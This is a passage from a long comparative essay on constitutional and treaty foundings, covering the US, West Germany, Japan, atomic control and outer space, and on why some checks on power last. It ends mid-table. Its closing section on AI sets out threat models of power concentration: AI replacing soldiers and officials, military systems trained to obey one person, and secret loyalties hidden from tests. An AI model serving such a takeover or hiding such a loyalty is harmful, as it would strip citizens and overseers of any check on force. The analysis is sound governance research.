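| Bill of Rights | Promises made to win ratification, 1788 | 109 days | 30 months | No clear date | Yes, in spring 1789 |
| West German Basic Law | Allied authorisation, 1 July 1948 | 249 days | 9 months | No clear date | No, the text created it |
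| West German military amendments | Entry into NATO, May 1955 | No clear start | 10 months after entry | Growth of the army | Barely, with a few thousand soldiers |
| Japanese constitution | Defeat and occupation, 1945 | 8 days for the American draft | 15 months | Far Eastern Commission, 26 February 1946 | The old army was gone and the new one began in 1950 |
| Atomic energy | Disputed, 1944–46 | 7 weeks for the consultants' plan | Never | Disputed, 1945–49 | Yes, for the United States only |
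| Outer Space Treaty | Sputnik, 4 October 1957 | 175 days | 16 months, or 10 years from Sputnik | No clear date | Rockets existed, but no one had reached the Moon or put a bomb in orbit |

The best-known contrast in drafting time, between Japan's week and West Germany's eight months, depends on when drafting is considered finished. American officers finished their draft of Japan's constitution in eight days, but the Japanese kept changing the text until the Diet's last vote on 7 October 1946. If drafting is counted up to that vote, Japan took 245 days, four fewer than West Germany.

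None of the three constitutions was unusually quick. *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?* (Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount, 2009) covers 148 randomly chosen constitutions written since 1789. The average process took 16 months and the median took 10. A few very slow cases raise the average, such as Myanmar's 2008 constitution, which took 17 years, while Romania's king had a new constitution in about two weeks in 1938. The paper usually counts from the official announcement of a new constitution to its promulgation. Counted in roughly the same way, the American Constitution took 16 months, from Congress's call to the ninth ratification, and the Basic Law took almost 11. The paper gives eight months for Japan, which fits a count from the outline that the cabinet published in March 1946.

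These figures measure how long people took, which may be less than how long they had. The Philadelphia delegates stopped in September 1787 because they had finished, and nobody knows whether they could have struck the same bargain in 1790. Statisticians call such an observation censored, meaning that it gives only a minimum for the true length. Most rows in the table are censored, because once an agreement was signed, we can't observe when the window would have closed.

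Of the founding texts, only Japan's had a window with a datable end, when other governments were about to gain a say. The clearest later example is Germany in March 2025, when the outgoing Bundestag amended the Basic Law days before a new one met in which the same parties fell short of two thirds. In both cases the people acting knew the deadline in advance, and the window closed because of a change in whose consent was needed. That can happen without anyone learning who will hold the most power, so these cases give little support to the veil of ignorance.

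### Which checks came first

The American and West German founders each created a government and limited it in a single document, so the limits took effect along with the powers. The Outer Space Treaty and West Germany's military amendments of 1956 are the clearest cases of a limit that came before the power it restrained. Even in those cases the margin was small, as the first West German volunteers had been appointed four months before the amendments took effect, and the Soviet Union had successfully tested its fractional orbital missile two days before it signed the treaty.

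Article 9 could count as a third case, since it came three years before Japan's new armed forces. But its drafters wanted to stop an old power from returning, and they knew a good deal about that power. The Bill of Rights is a counterexample, since Congress drafted it after the new government had started work, with the winning side in control.

Several windows also reopened. West Germany added checks on its army seven years after adopting the Basic Law and an emergency code after nineteen. The Far Eastern Commission invited Japan to reconsider its constitution, though no Japanese government took up the offer. In atomic energy, the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not take effect until 1970.

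### Moving the dates for atomic energy

The length of the atomic window depends heavily on the dates chosen. It could reasonably start when Niels Bohr raised international control with Churchill in May 1944, when Hiroshima made the bomb public in August 1945, or when the United Nations created its atomic commission in January 1946. It could end with Stalin's decision to launch a crash programme, the commission's vote for Baruch's proposals, which had no effect, or the first Soviet test.

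| Opening | Crash programme, August 1945 | UN commission's vote, end of December 1946 | Soviet test, 29 August 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohr meets Churchill, May 1944 | 15 months | 31 months | 63 months |
| Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | Under a month | 17 months | 49 months |
| UN creates the commission, 24 January 1946 | Never open | 11 months | 43 months |

The estimates range from zero to more than five years. Even the shortest nonzero estimate may be too long, because the American and Soviet governments may never have been willing at the same time.

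The closing date also depends on why we think agreement failed. The Soviet test of August 1949 seems a natural choice because it ended the American monopoly. But in the model of two rivals dividing a prize, the range of deals both would accept is widest when their chances are equal. The test brought the two sides closer to equality, so on that model it looks more like an opening than a closing. Later events partly fit this reading. The superpowers agreed to limit nuclear tests in 1963 and the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, when each had a large arsenal. By then, though, neither was offering to give up the bomb, so they were bargaining over something else.

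### The constitutions nobody remembers

Famous foundings are a poor sample because people remember the ones that lasted. Ginsburg and Bisarya, who looked at how constitution drafters coped with deadlines and unexpected events, admit to "selecting on the dependent variable" because they studied only completed constitutions. They note that time pressure can force an agreement or break one apart. A sample of completed constitutions will overrepresent the cases where it forced one.

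*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) provides a better comparison. It covers every national constitution the researchers could identify from 1789 to 2006, leaving out Britain, which has no single written one. Of 792 constitutions, governments had replaced 518 and formally suspended 82, and 192 were still in force. The mean lifespan was 17 years. About half had ended by 18 years, around 7% lasted less than two years, and 19% lasted at least 50. Publicity for the researchers' later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives the median as 19 years.

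In 2026 the American, Japanese and German constitutions are 237, 79 and 77 years old. If three constitutions drawn at random each had a 19% chance of reaching 50, the chance of all three doing so would be less than 1%. The comparison is a little unfair, since constitutions last longer in rich democracies. The 2007 paper gives a mean lifespan of 32 years for Western Europe, against about 12 for Latin America and 10 for Africa. Brian Christopher Jones, a law lecturer at Liverpool, counted 95 constitutions in Western Europe, the United States and Canada and found a mean of 43 years, which the American, Japanese and German constitutions have also passed.

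A constitution's era doesn't explain its survival either. *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) reports that eighteen independent states wrote 37 constitutions between 1789 and 1814, and that only the American and Norwegian ones survive. France was on its seventh by the end of 1814. Ginsburg and Melton found that 14 of the more than 900 constitutions written since 1789 had lasted 100 years, though many of the others were too recent to have done so.

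### What the lifespans measure

Elkins and his co-authors trace most replacements to a head of government who sees the constitution as an obstacle. A war or crisis often makes it more tempting to set the constitution aside. The leader may still obey it if others seem likely to enforce it. Otherwise, the leader can amend, reinterpret or replace it. On this theory, a constitution lasts longer when people will defend it and when it is easy to adapt.

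The data broadly support the theory. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009) estimate that a constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average has a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, against 13% for one that is one standard deviation harder. Court review is also associated with longer life, and so is public ratification, but only in democracies. The American Constitution fits the theory poorly. In *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, they compare it to Jeanne Calment, the Frenchwoman who lived to 122 despite smoking until she was 117 and consuming a lot of chocolate and port. Japan's constitution is also a poor fit, since it has lasted despite being hard to amend and written under occupation.

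The study has a serious limit for anyone interested in checks, because it measures how long texts last, and a text can outlive the check inside it. In the 1990s and 2000s presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia had their constitutions amended so that they could stand for re-election. The constitutions survived because they could be amended, but the original limits on the president's time in office were lost. Japan's Article 9 lasted in a similar way, through reinterpretation. A check can also outlive its text, since a new constitution often copies much of the old one. Elkins and colleagues compared new constitutions with the ones they replaced across 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53.

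The short lives of constitutions weaken the claim that early rules persist, because the typical founding settles matters for less than a generation. They also show that new foundings are frequent. Ginsburg and colleagues estimate that countries replace four or five constitutions in an average year and amend ten to fifteen. But many of these changes are opportunities to remove a limit. In 1937 President Getúlio Vargas of Brazil, whom the constitution barred from standing again, declared it void and issued another that let him stay in office.

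Crisis is less necessary than the five cases suggest. About half of new constitutions follow within three years of a war, coup, economic crisis or similar upheaval. Sweden replaced a constitution more than 160 years old in the 1970s without one. Haste is not always necessary or wise either. Aydin-Cakir's *Duration of the constitution-making process as an indicator of post-constitutional political uncertainty* examined the most recent constitutions of 140 countries and found that longer processes went with more guarantees of judicial independence. It contrasts Egypt, which wrote a constitution in eight months in 2012, with Tunisia, which took 24 months and protected its judges better on paper. This is a correlation, and West Germany created a powerful court in about the time Egypt took. Tunisia's protections also failed within a decade, when President Kais Saied took control of the state and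 replaced the constitution in 2022.

The census of constitutions does not cover treaties. No comparable record exists of attempts to limit a weapon or technology before it arrived, including the proposals that no government took up, so there is no base rate against which to judge the Outer Space Treaty.

### Critical junctures

Political scientists call a founding moment a critical juncture. They usually describe long stable periods broken by short ones in which leaders can choose among several paths, after which the chosen path becomes hard to leave. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, complain that scholars use the idea casually. They define a critical juncture more strictly, as a relatively short period in which the choices of those involved are much more likely to affect the outcome in question than they are before or afterwards.

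"Relatively short" means short compared with what follows. A decade can be a critical juncture if its effects last a century, but not if the outcome comes a year later. By this standard, the ten years from Sputnik to the Outer Space Treaty can qualify, since the treaty has now stood for nearly six times as long. The standard is sensible for historians but of little help to people in the middle of events, who can't yet know how long the results will last. It also means that critical junctures can't be evidence that windows are brief, because they are brief by definition.

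Two of their other points are more useful here. First, a juncture is critical only for a particular institution. The year 1946 was a critical juncture for civilian control of atomic energy in the United States, where Congress had real alternatives, but probably not for international control. Second, a critical juncture need not produce change. If change was possible and leaders considered and rejected it, the episode still counts, and leaving out these "near misses" biases any comparison. Capoccia's earlier work on Europe between the wars followed this rule by studying democracies that survived a crisis alongside those that collapsed.

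Bohr's 1944 approach to Roosevelt and Churchill may have been a near miss, but only if a different answer from them could plausibly have changed what Stalin did. The evidence doesn't settle whether it could have.

Capoccia and Kelemen also separate critical junctures from slow causes that eventually pass a threshold. In their view, a cause that builds steadily creates no short period when choices matter more than usual. The bargaining model is closer to this slow kind of change, because the range of possible deals shrinks as one rival pulls ahead. If power shifts that way, the parties have no special moment to wait for, and each month of delay does them a little more harm than the last.

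### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, gave a different reason for acting early in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee well enough which changes it needs. Early in the twentieth century, for example, a British royal commission judged that the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from unsealed roads. By the time a technology's harms are obvious, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

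On this account, the window for setting limits can close even when everyone still wants to be fair, because people have come to depend on the technology. The account also gives a reason to expect early drafters to guard against the wrong thing.

Collingridge's problem affected the five cases unevenly. The space treaty's drafters gave little thought to a world that would depend on satellites, and the consultants of 1946 trusted in denatured fuel. The problem was much milder for the West Germans in 1956, because an army is an old kind of power and they had a recent, detailed record of how one had escaped control. Limits on a familiar power in new hands can therefore be set early without much guesswork.

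Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that people can easily correct later. This matches the finding that easily amended constitutions last longer, but it creates a problem for checks on power. A rule that is easy to correct when it proves mistaken is also easy to remove when it becomes inconvenient, as the South American presidents found with their term limits. Drafters have reason to make a rule easy to change when they know little, but hard to change when they distrust whoever comes next.

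### How far "brief" is justified

A particular offer can expire quickly, as the Japanese case and the Bundestag's last votes of 2025 show. In such cases only the commitment had to be made in time, and the detailed work could follow. The Japanese cabinet accepted the American draft 18 days after the drafters had started, but the constitution took another 14 months to come into force.

The evidence for a general rule that windows are brief is much weaker. The four founding texts that succeeded took between nine and sixteen months to go from first drafting to binding force. Willingness to negotiate lasted far longer than that in the space case, and at least twice as long in the American case if it began with the Annapolis invitation. Three of those four windows have no clear closing date, and the atomic window could be given almost any length. The wider evidence on constitutions suggests that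 domestic windows reopen every couple of decades on average, though often because someone wants fewer limits.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's more serious claim is that a window might close for good because one party has become too strong to need anyone else's agreement. None of the five cases can test this. The United States came nearest to that position during its atomic monopoly, which lasted from 1945 to 1949.

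## What made some checks last

Four of the five foundings produced checks that are still law, but those checks have worked unevenly. The United States has held elections on schedule since 1788, but the Senate has never convicted an impeached president. West Germany's constitutional court ruled against a chancellor. Japan has built armed forces despite keeping its constitutional ban on them. The Baruch Plan never took effect, so it can help explain why parties fail to agree but not why a check lasts. Several common explanations of why parties agreed to checks explain little about why those checks lasted.

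### Not knowing who would win

The veil of ignorance fits West Germany best, because two parties with 27 seats each wrote rules for a government that either might lead. It also fits the ban on claiming the Moon, but it fits the American case less well. Mittal, Rakove and Weingast (2010), in *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences*, deny that the states' delegates stood behind any "veil of political ignorance" when they judged how the plan would affect their vital interests. They describe the Constitution partly as a mutual security pact that limited the states' power to threaten one another and protected their borders against breakaway movements. A state could want those guarantees while knowing exactly how strong it was. Japan got its check in 1946 without any such veil.

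*Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (Jon Elster, 1995) sorts the motives of constitution-makers into interest, passion and reason, and defines reason as an impartial concern for the public good or for rights. A dispute in July 1787 shows the difference between interest and reason. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts wanted to cap the number of new western states so that they could never outnumber the Atlantic ones. Roger Sherman of Connecticut replied that the delegates' own grandchildren might live in the west, an appeal to self-interest under uncertainty, as the veil theory describes. George Mason argued that new states must be equals because it was right, even if the old states lost by it.

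Of Elster's examples, the one that fits the veil theory worst is Czechoslovakia after the fall of Communism. Václav Havel's advisers wrote the law for the first free election. Single-member districts would have let their movement sweep the seats, and Havel preferred that system for other reasons. But the advisers chose proportional representation so that every political group, including the Communists, would have seats. They limited themselves even though they could see that their movement was going to win. Elster got this account partly from one of Havel's collaborators, who had reason to present it favorably.

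In *Comments on Elster*, the law professor Louis Michael Seidman (2009) questioned whether anyone can keep the three motives apart. In 1787, small states argued for equality among states and large states for equality among voters, and each side's principle matched its interest. Elster answers that appeals to principle would gain nothing if nobody ever cared about the public good.

### Thirteen states and one bomb

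In 1787 no state could expect to control the new government. The Constitution gave Virginia, the largest state, ten of the 65 seats in the first House of Representatives. The four largest delegations together had 32, one short of a majority, and each state had two senators. Any state might be outvoted, so every state had some reason to want a rule that protected minorities.

In 1946 the United States had every atomic bomb, so a ban or an inspectorate would have affected it very differently from the Soviet Union. Under the new US Constitution, a state that lost a vote in Congress could try to change the House within two years, but a government that misjudged an atomic agreement might be unable to correct its mistake. The American lead also encouraged officials to ask for too much, as the earlier bargaining arithmetic suggests.

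The Philadelphia delegates let the Constitution take effect once nine states had ratified it, so a few holdouts could not block it. Rhode Island stayed out until 1790 with little harm to the others. The atomic negotiators had no such option, because an authority without the Soviet Union would have left out the country the Americans most wanted to restrain.

Some delegates to the 1787 convention raised the threat of force. Elster quotes Gunning Bedford of Delaware, who said that if the large states dissolved the union, the small ones would find "some foreign ally of more honor and good faith". Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania answered that if persuasion did not unite the country, the sword would. Both sides later softened these remarks. Neither the large states nor the small ones could dictate terms, because each group could do the other serious damage.

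But unequal power alone can't explain why the Baruch Plan failed in 1946. General MacArthur's advantage over the Japanese cabinet that February was far greater than Truman's over Stalin, and the resulting constitution has not been amended in eighty years. In Article 9, the strong party wrote a limit on the weak one. The Baruch Plan required the strongest state to bind both itself and a rival it could not compel. A very unequal balance of power therefore makes it easy to impose limits on the weaker side but hard to get the stronger side to accept them.

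Elster distinguishes a threat, which concerns harm the speaker would do, from a warning, which concerns harm the speaker says he can't control. This distinction helps to describe how the Americans used their advantage. In Poland in 1989, the Communist government's negotiators warned the opposition movement Solidarity that the Soviet Union might intervene, but avoided making threats of their own. Whitney did much the same in Tokyo when he told ministers that MacArthur might not be able to protect the emperor.

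Japan's constitutional ban on armed forces stayed in place but lost some of its effect. When the United States wanted Japanese soldiers in 1950, it stopped insisting on the ban, and Japanese governments began to read it more loosely. Civilian control of the American bomb had a firmer basis. The army already had the weapon in 1946, so in that case too, people knew whom the limit would bind when they set it, but Congress had lawful authority over the army and used it.

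### Defeat, crisis and occupation

Elster thought that new constitutions almost always follow a crisis, although a later count put the share at about half. He thought it paradoxical that people seldom find the will to rewrite basic rules until they are in trouble, because trouble encourages fear and threats when the task calls for calm argument.

Defeat removed the Nazis and the Japanese generals from the bargaining, so nobody needed their consent. Defeat did less to discredit the older institutions. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton note in *Baghdad, Tokyo, Kabul* that Japanese officials thought better enforcement of the 1889 constitution would satisfy the Allies. Germany after 1918 is a stronger counterexample, because the constitution that followed that defeat restrained the country's rulers for less than fourteen years. The atomic case had the greatest shock of the five, but the two governments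 that would have had to give up power had just won the war.

Defeat does not explain why some checks lasted, but outside pressure might. Elster distinguishes upstream constraints, which whoever convenes an assembly imposes on it, from downstream constraints, which come from whoever must later approve its work. The Philadelphia delegates ignored the old Congress's instruction to revise the Articles of Confederation, but they had to take the states into account because the states had to ratify the new constitution.

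The Allies imposed both kinds of constraint on the West Germans, with mixed success. Elster attributes some of the Germans' freedom from these constraints to the Communist takeover in Prague in February 1948. The Germans argued that a referendum would give Communists a platform and that a weak central government would be vulnerable. They also benefited from divisions among the Allies and from Britain's wish to stop paying for the occupation.

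Constitutions written under occupation have a poor record overall. Elkins and colleagues identified 107 military occupations of independent states since 1816 and 42 constitutions written during them or within three years afterwards. These constitutions had a life expectancy of about 13 years, against 17 for all constitutions. Of the few that outlived the occupation, half were gone within two years. Elkins and colleagues think people who expect a foreign army to enforce the rules do not learn to enforce them themselves. Cuba's 1902 constitution, for example, gave the United States a right to intervene. Rival Cuban factions refused to compromise because each hoped to bring the Americans in on its side.

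Russia was the principal occupier in 14 of the 42 cases, and many of the constitutions date from the Cold War, so the average is weak evidence of what a democratic occupier can achieve. Even where an occupier created a check, something else has to explain why it survived after the troops stopped enforcing it.

### Drafts prepared in advance

People who hope to influence a founding often prepare a text and wait for the moment to use it. Mittal and colleagues find little record of what the delegates or the public expected the 1787 convention to do. Madison's preparations are the main exception, and they explain much of the convention's course. In *Constituent Assemblies*, Elster, Gargarella and colleagues observe that elected assemblies made nearly all genuine modern constitutions, but that unelected bodies often prepared them, as the experts at Herrenchiemsee did for the West German constitution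 drafted in Bonn. The drafters of the space treaty could copy from the Antarctic Treaty and UN resolutions.

The atomic negotiators also had a draft, the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme. It was more detailed than anything the Virginians brought to Philadelphia, and it failed. In Tokyo in February 1946 there were two competing drafts, and MacArthur's prevailed because he held power, whatever its merits. A prepared draft gives its drafters influence over the content and saves time if the parties are already willing to agree, but it does not make them willing, and it has no clear connection with whether a check lasts.

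### Courts as insurance

Elster found that parliaments that wrote constitutions in Eastern Europe after 1989 tended to give parliament the leading role. He could not explain their creation of strong constitutional courts the same way, because no court took part in the drafting. Tom Ginsburg's *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts* (2002) offered an explanation he called the insurance model.

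A party that writes a constitution may lose the next election. A court that can strike down laws will obstruct the party while it governs, but will also protect it when it is out of power. The party should accept the court if the probability of losing, multiplied by the harm that losing would do, exceeds the harm from having judges rule against it. Suppose that losing would do a party 10 units of harm. With an even chance of losing, it should accept a court whose rulings would do it up to 5 units of harm. If it is 90% sure of winning, it should accept no more than 1 unit. Ginsburg adds that a court is cheap insurance because it needs far fewer members than a second chamber of parliament.

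A rival theory treats courts as a way for the strongest party to make its promises believable. It predicts strong courts where one party dominates, because smaller parties will demand protection before they agree. Ginsburg's model predicts weak courts in those places, because the dominant party expects to govern and wants few limits on its power. He compared eighteen countries, using data from Eastern Europe, and found that powerful and independent courts tended to appear where politics was divided or deadlocked.

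Eighteen countries is a small sample. A later study that Ginsburg co-wrote, *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?*, covers 204 countries from 1781 to 2011. It found substantial evidence that domestic electoral politics drove the adoption of review by courts, but no general evidence that federalism, ideas or the spread of norms between countries did. These results concern when countries adopt review, not whether governments obey the judges.

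West Germany fits the insurance model closely. Japan fits it in a different way, because the party that has governed for most of the time since 1955 had little need of protection from its opponents. The Americans gave Japan's Supreme Court the power to strike down laws, but the court has avoided ruling on Article 9. In the United States, the Federalists lost the elections of 1800 and created sixteen judgeships before they left office. Jefferson's party abolished the judgeships in 1802, but it could not dismiss John Marshall, the Federalist chief justice, who served until 1835. The model barely applies to the atomic and space negotiations, because no court could have compelled the United States or the Soviet Union to do anything.

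Scholars disagree about whether insecure rulers allow courts to be independent. According to the theory of "strategic pressure" in *Judges and Politicians*, political competition makes courts less independent in regimes that are neither settled democracies nor settled autocracies, because weak governments need obedient judges more than strong ones do. Davis (2025), in *The ‘Case’ for Independent Courts*, extends the insurance model to autocracies and argues that leaders at greater risk of losing office tolerate independent courts as protection against reprisals. West Germany built a strong court even though it was hardly a settled democracy in 1949, but its politicians were working under foreign supervision.

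A court can also fail when its protection is most needed. *Judicial Independence and Court-Curbing* (Versteeg, 2026) describes recent efforts in several established democracies to limit courts whose rulings displeased other institutions. Some courts have resisted successfully, and others have lost their independence. Judges have no troops, so courts depend on other people being willing to defend them.

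### Checks that citizens defend together

In their study of military occupations, Elkins and colleagues summarize the political scientist Barry Weingast's argument about when people will defend a constitution. Unlike an ordinary contract, which a court can enforce, a constitution has no outside enforcer. It lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no powerful party expects to do better by breaking it. The prospect of many citizens resisting together can deter a ruler, but resisting alone is dangerous and useless.

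In an example with invented numbers, two groups of citizens will each lose 3 if a president's breach of the constitution stands. Resisting adds a loss of 1 and stops the breach only if both groups do it. A group that resists therefore loses 1 if the other joins in and 4 if it does not, while a group that stays quiet loses 3 either way. Resisting is the better choice only for a group that thinks the chance of the other joining is above one third. A written rule helps by giving both groups the same public sign that a breach has occurred, so each has more reason to expect the other to act. A president who foresees this may never attempt the breach.

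According to *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta*, a self-enforcing constitution needs clear public limits and a bargain that benefits both rulers and citizens. The United States met these conditions only in part. *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (Mittal and Weingast, 2013) argues that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800 except on slavery. Northerners and southerners disagreed about what the Constitution required on that issue, so it gave them no common signal. The paper adds that the Civil War ended slavery as a source of political division, after which democracy became self-enforcing again, for white men.

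Japan's constitution lasted partly because conservatives and the left could each protect the part they cared about most, which was the emperor for conservatives and Article 9 for the left. After 1955 the Socialists and their allies had enough seats to keep the article but too few to abolish the imperial house. Elkins and colleagues also think it helped that officials wrote the text in everyday Japanese, since the 1889 constitution had been hard for ordinary readers to follow. The new constitution's rights were familiar too. Of 63 constitutions in force in 1946 or before, Japan's own from 1889 had the most similar rights, and the American one ranked sixth.

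Agreements among states are harder to make self-enforcing. In *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, de Figueiredo and Weingast (1997) identify two dilemmas that every federation must solve: how to stop the centre from overwhelming its members, and how to stop the members from taking the benefits without doing their share. The Articles of Confederation failed to solve the second. The atomic authority proposed in 1946 would have faced both, since a weak authority could not have caught cheats and the Soviet government feared that a strong one would be under American control in practice.

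With only two great powers, there was also no group of third parties able to restrain one that cheated. The only remaining check was the threat to respond in kind. By 1967 each superpower could have answered a bomb in orbit with one of its own, whereas in 1946 the Soviet Union had no bomb with which to answer an American breach.

### Cost and verification

A government cannot hide a cancelled election or a large army, so domestic checks rarely fail because a breach went unnoticed. Verification mattered most in the atomic talks, because a single hidden breach there could have been decisive.

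The difficulty of keeping a promise varied in all the cases. American protection made it easy for Japan to do without a large army, until the Korean War changed American demands. In space, countries have kept the ban on orbital weapons, which required them to give up little, but the limits on ownership loosened once mining looked profitable.

Still, some checks have held even though they greatly disadvantage the people they restrain. California would gain a great deal if Senate seats followed population, but Article V requires the small states' consent to such a change, and their senators can also vote against it. Adenauer also gave up a television company he badly wanted.

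It is circular to say that governments kept a rule because it constrained them little if the only evidence for this is that they kept it. For the space treaty, Cyrus Vance's testimony to senators before they voted provides separate evidence from the time. No such testimony exists for Japan, and nobody knows how large an army its governments would have built without Article 9.

### Leaving hard questions open

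Elster advised keeping experts to a minimum in constitution-making, partly because lawyers resist the deliberately ambiguous wording that consensus may need. The American drafters protected slavery without naming it and did not say whether a state could leave the union. The West German drafters left out an emergency code and the organisation of an army. The space negotiators did not define where space begins or say whether a company could own what it mined there.

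The atomic negotiations are the best evidence that leaving punishment out of an agreement helps. The consultants deliberately left it out of their plan, and after Baruch added it, the veto became the main dispute. But Gromyko's proposal kept mines and plants under national control, so the United States and the Soviet Union would have disagreed even if Baruch had never mentioned punishment.

Under Weingast's theory, gaps in the rules weaken a limit on power because people can't tell when to resist. Japanese governments exploited the undefined term "war potential", and the Soviet Union tested missiles that stopped just short of a full orbit. The outcome seems to depend on whether people later agree on how to fill the gap. West Germany filled its two gaps in 1956 and 1968 with the support of both large parties. The Americans never reached agreement on secession and fought a war over it.

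### The five cases compared

| | United States, 1787 | West Germany, 1949–56 | Japan, 1946 | Atomic energy, 1946 | Outer space, 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about who would hold power | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Old order discredited by shock or defeat | Partly | Yes | Partly | No, despite the shock | No |
| Outside party able to insist | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Draft ready beforehand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
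| Body with its own interest in enforcing | Yes, weakened by parties | Yes | Partly | Planned, never created | No |
| Low cost of compliance | Mixed | Mostly | Yes, until 1950 | No | Yes |
| Easy verification | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Silence on hard questions | Yes | Yes | Partly | Until Baruch | Yes |
| Result | Text lasted, some checks weakened | Lasted in text and effect | Text lasted, limit loosened | No agreement | Orbital weapons ban kept so far |

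Eight yes-or-no factors can combine in 256 ways, and the historical cases cover only five of them, so many explanations fit. Japan's check was created without uncertainty about who would hold power, and the American and space checks were created without an outside party, so neither factor is necessary for creating a check. Every case had a ready draft, so these cases can't show whether having one makes a difference.

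Defeat and foreign occupation came together in West Germany and Japan and were absent elsewhere, so we can't separate their effects. We also can't separate the effects of high cost and difficult verification, since only the atomic talks had both and only the atomic talks failed. The two treaties have neither an enforcing body nor a police force because they are agreements between states. We therefore can't tell from these cases whether West Germany's checks lasted because of its court or because any check is easier to enforce inside a single state.

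Comparing checks within one constitution avoids some of these problems. The American rules on elections and impeachment date from the same summer and are equally hard to amend. Every election has challengers who want it to take place, while convicting a president usually requires votes from senators in the president's own party. This difference in who wants the rule enforced is a plausible reason why elections have worked as a check and impeachment has not, although it is also much easier to tell that an election is overdue than that a president deserves removal.

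West Germany and Japan shared advantages that the table leaves out. Both grew rich quickly, and American forces protected both for decades. A sceptic could attribute the survival of their postwar constitutions to that combination, and the cases here include no poor or unprotected country with the same rules for comparison.

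## Where AI resembles these cases and where it does not

Public figures compare AI with the atomic bomb far more often than with any constitution. A Foreign Affairs article from autumn 2026 collects and criticises their remarks. Minval, an Azerbaijani news site, published it in Russian, and Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza* ("Luck can run out") summarises it in Romanian. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, often mentions the International Atomic Energy Agency when asked how to regulate AI. Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, has likened himself to Leo Szilard. Scholars draw the comparison too, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that take lessons for AI from nuclear history.

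AI resembles the historical cases mainly in the position of the people who would have to agree on limits, so the comparison does not require AI to behave like a bomb. These people expect a new power but disagree about when it will arrive, as Bush and Groves did about the Soviet bomb. Only a few governments and companies can build the strongest systems. The useful and dangerous forms of AI depend on the same equipment, as reactors and bombs did, so a plain ban would deny everyone the benefits.

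The constitutional cases also resemble AI in a way that the bomb does not. They concern who commands force inside a country, and a takeover from within is one of the dangers that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe.

### Soldiers, officials and taxpayers

Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, took the title of his essay *These Parchment Barriers* (September 2026) from Madison. He says the essay gives his own views, not OpenAI's. He writes that governments have always needed soldiers and police to use force, officials to run the administration, and taxpayers whose work paid for both, and that most of these people had to be willing. AI could remove each need, because autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers, software could replace the officials, and data centres could produce the revenue that now comes from wages. Ball argues that elections might continue while voters lost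 any real influence.

The Weimar Republic supports his premise. When the army would not stop the coup of March 1920, the government fled Berlin. Civil servants then refused to work for the rebels, workers held a general strike, and the coup collapsed within days, though no court or constitutional article had stopped it.

In the earlier example, two groups face a president who breaks the constitution, and resistance always works if both join. Each group loses 3 if the breach stands and 1 if it resists. Suppose instead that joint resistance sometimes fails. Even a group that is certain the other will join then does better by resisting only if the chance of success is more than one in three. If an army without soldiers pushes the chance below one in three, neither group will resist, even though both can see that the president has broken the rule.

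Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how a small group might use AI to gain extreme power. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and its leaders had to persuade them that the work was at least acceptable. A group with an AI workforce could skip the persuasion. Designers might train military systems to obey a head of state instead of the law. Someone might also build a secret loyalty into them, or hack a whole army's systems at once.

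If designers can train a weapon to obey one person, they can also try to train it to refuse unlawful orders, and a legislature could require this before the army buys such weapons in large numbers. The nearest precedent is the West German amendments of 1956, when parliament set the rules while the army had only a few thousand soldiers. But a soldier can refuse an unlawful order that the drafters of the rules did not foresee, which a weapon might not do, and tests might fail to detect a weapon's secret loyalty to one person.

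For now, the companies that make AI systems can also refuse some government uses of them. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) recounts that Anthropic lost its contract with the US Department of Defense because it objected to some uses in autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department then labelled the company a supply chain risk, a label the courts have called unlawful. A government can punish or replace one company more easily than thousands of soldiers.

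Ball does not conclude that early limits are useless, but he thinks, as Madison did, that written limits need rival powers behind them. He opposes spreading power as widely as possible, because any malicious person could then do enormous harm, and he opposes letting one or a few companies control the economy. He wants people to be able to trace an AI system's high-stakes actions to a responsible person or organisation, but to remain free to use AI anonymously in many other settings.

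Ball's plan, like Madison's, works only if the rival powers keep wanting to oppose one another. Party loyalty exposed this weakness in Madison's plan. In Ball's, AI companies could merge or come to share an interest in government contracts. Ball also works for one of the companies that would need checking.

His argument weakens the domestic precedents more than the treaties. The ban on orbital weapons depends on each superpower's ability to respond in kind, and automation leaves that ability intact unless one country gets so far ahead that no other country can respond.

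### Companies with known leaders

The veil of ignorance may be too thin to help if the likely winners of the AI race are already known. A few companies lead the field, and their heads can estimate their own chances. An article in War on the Rocks compares these executives with the American president, who can order a nuclear strike alone. A company head may decide to release a model that other people later use to cause great harm. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while executives answer to investors. The article acknowledges doubts about how well the president's guardrails work, and the record of impeachment supports those doubts.

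We can know the candidates for extreme power without knowing which of them will win it. Hadshar argues that limits on such power serve almost everyone, including most of today's powerful people, who might otherwise lose out to their rivals. She also lists reasons why nobody may pull far ahead. An intelligence explosion might never happen or might soon fizzle out, and commercial competition could spread strong AI widely.

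The earlier bargaining model extends to more than two rivals. If each rival values a share of the prize at its square root, a rival whose chance of winning is p accepts any sure share above p². A deal is possible if these minimum shares add up to less than the whole prize.

| Rivals and their chances | Minimum shares added together | Left over to bargain with |
|---|---|---|
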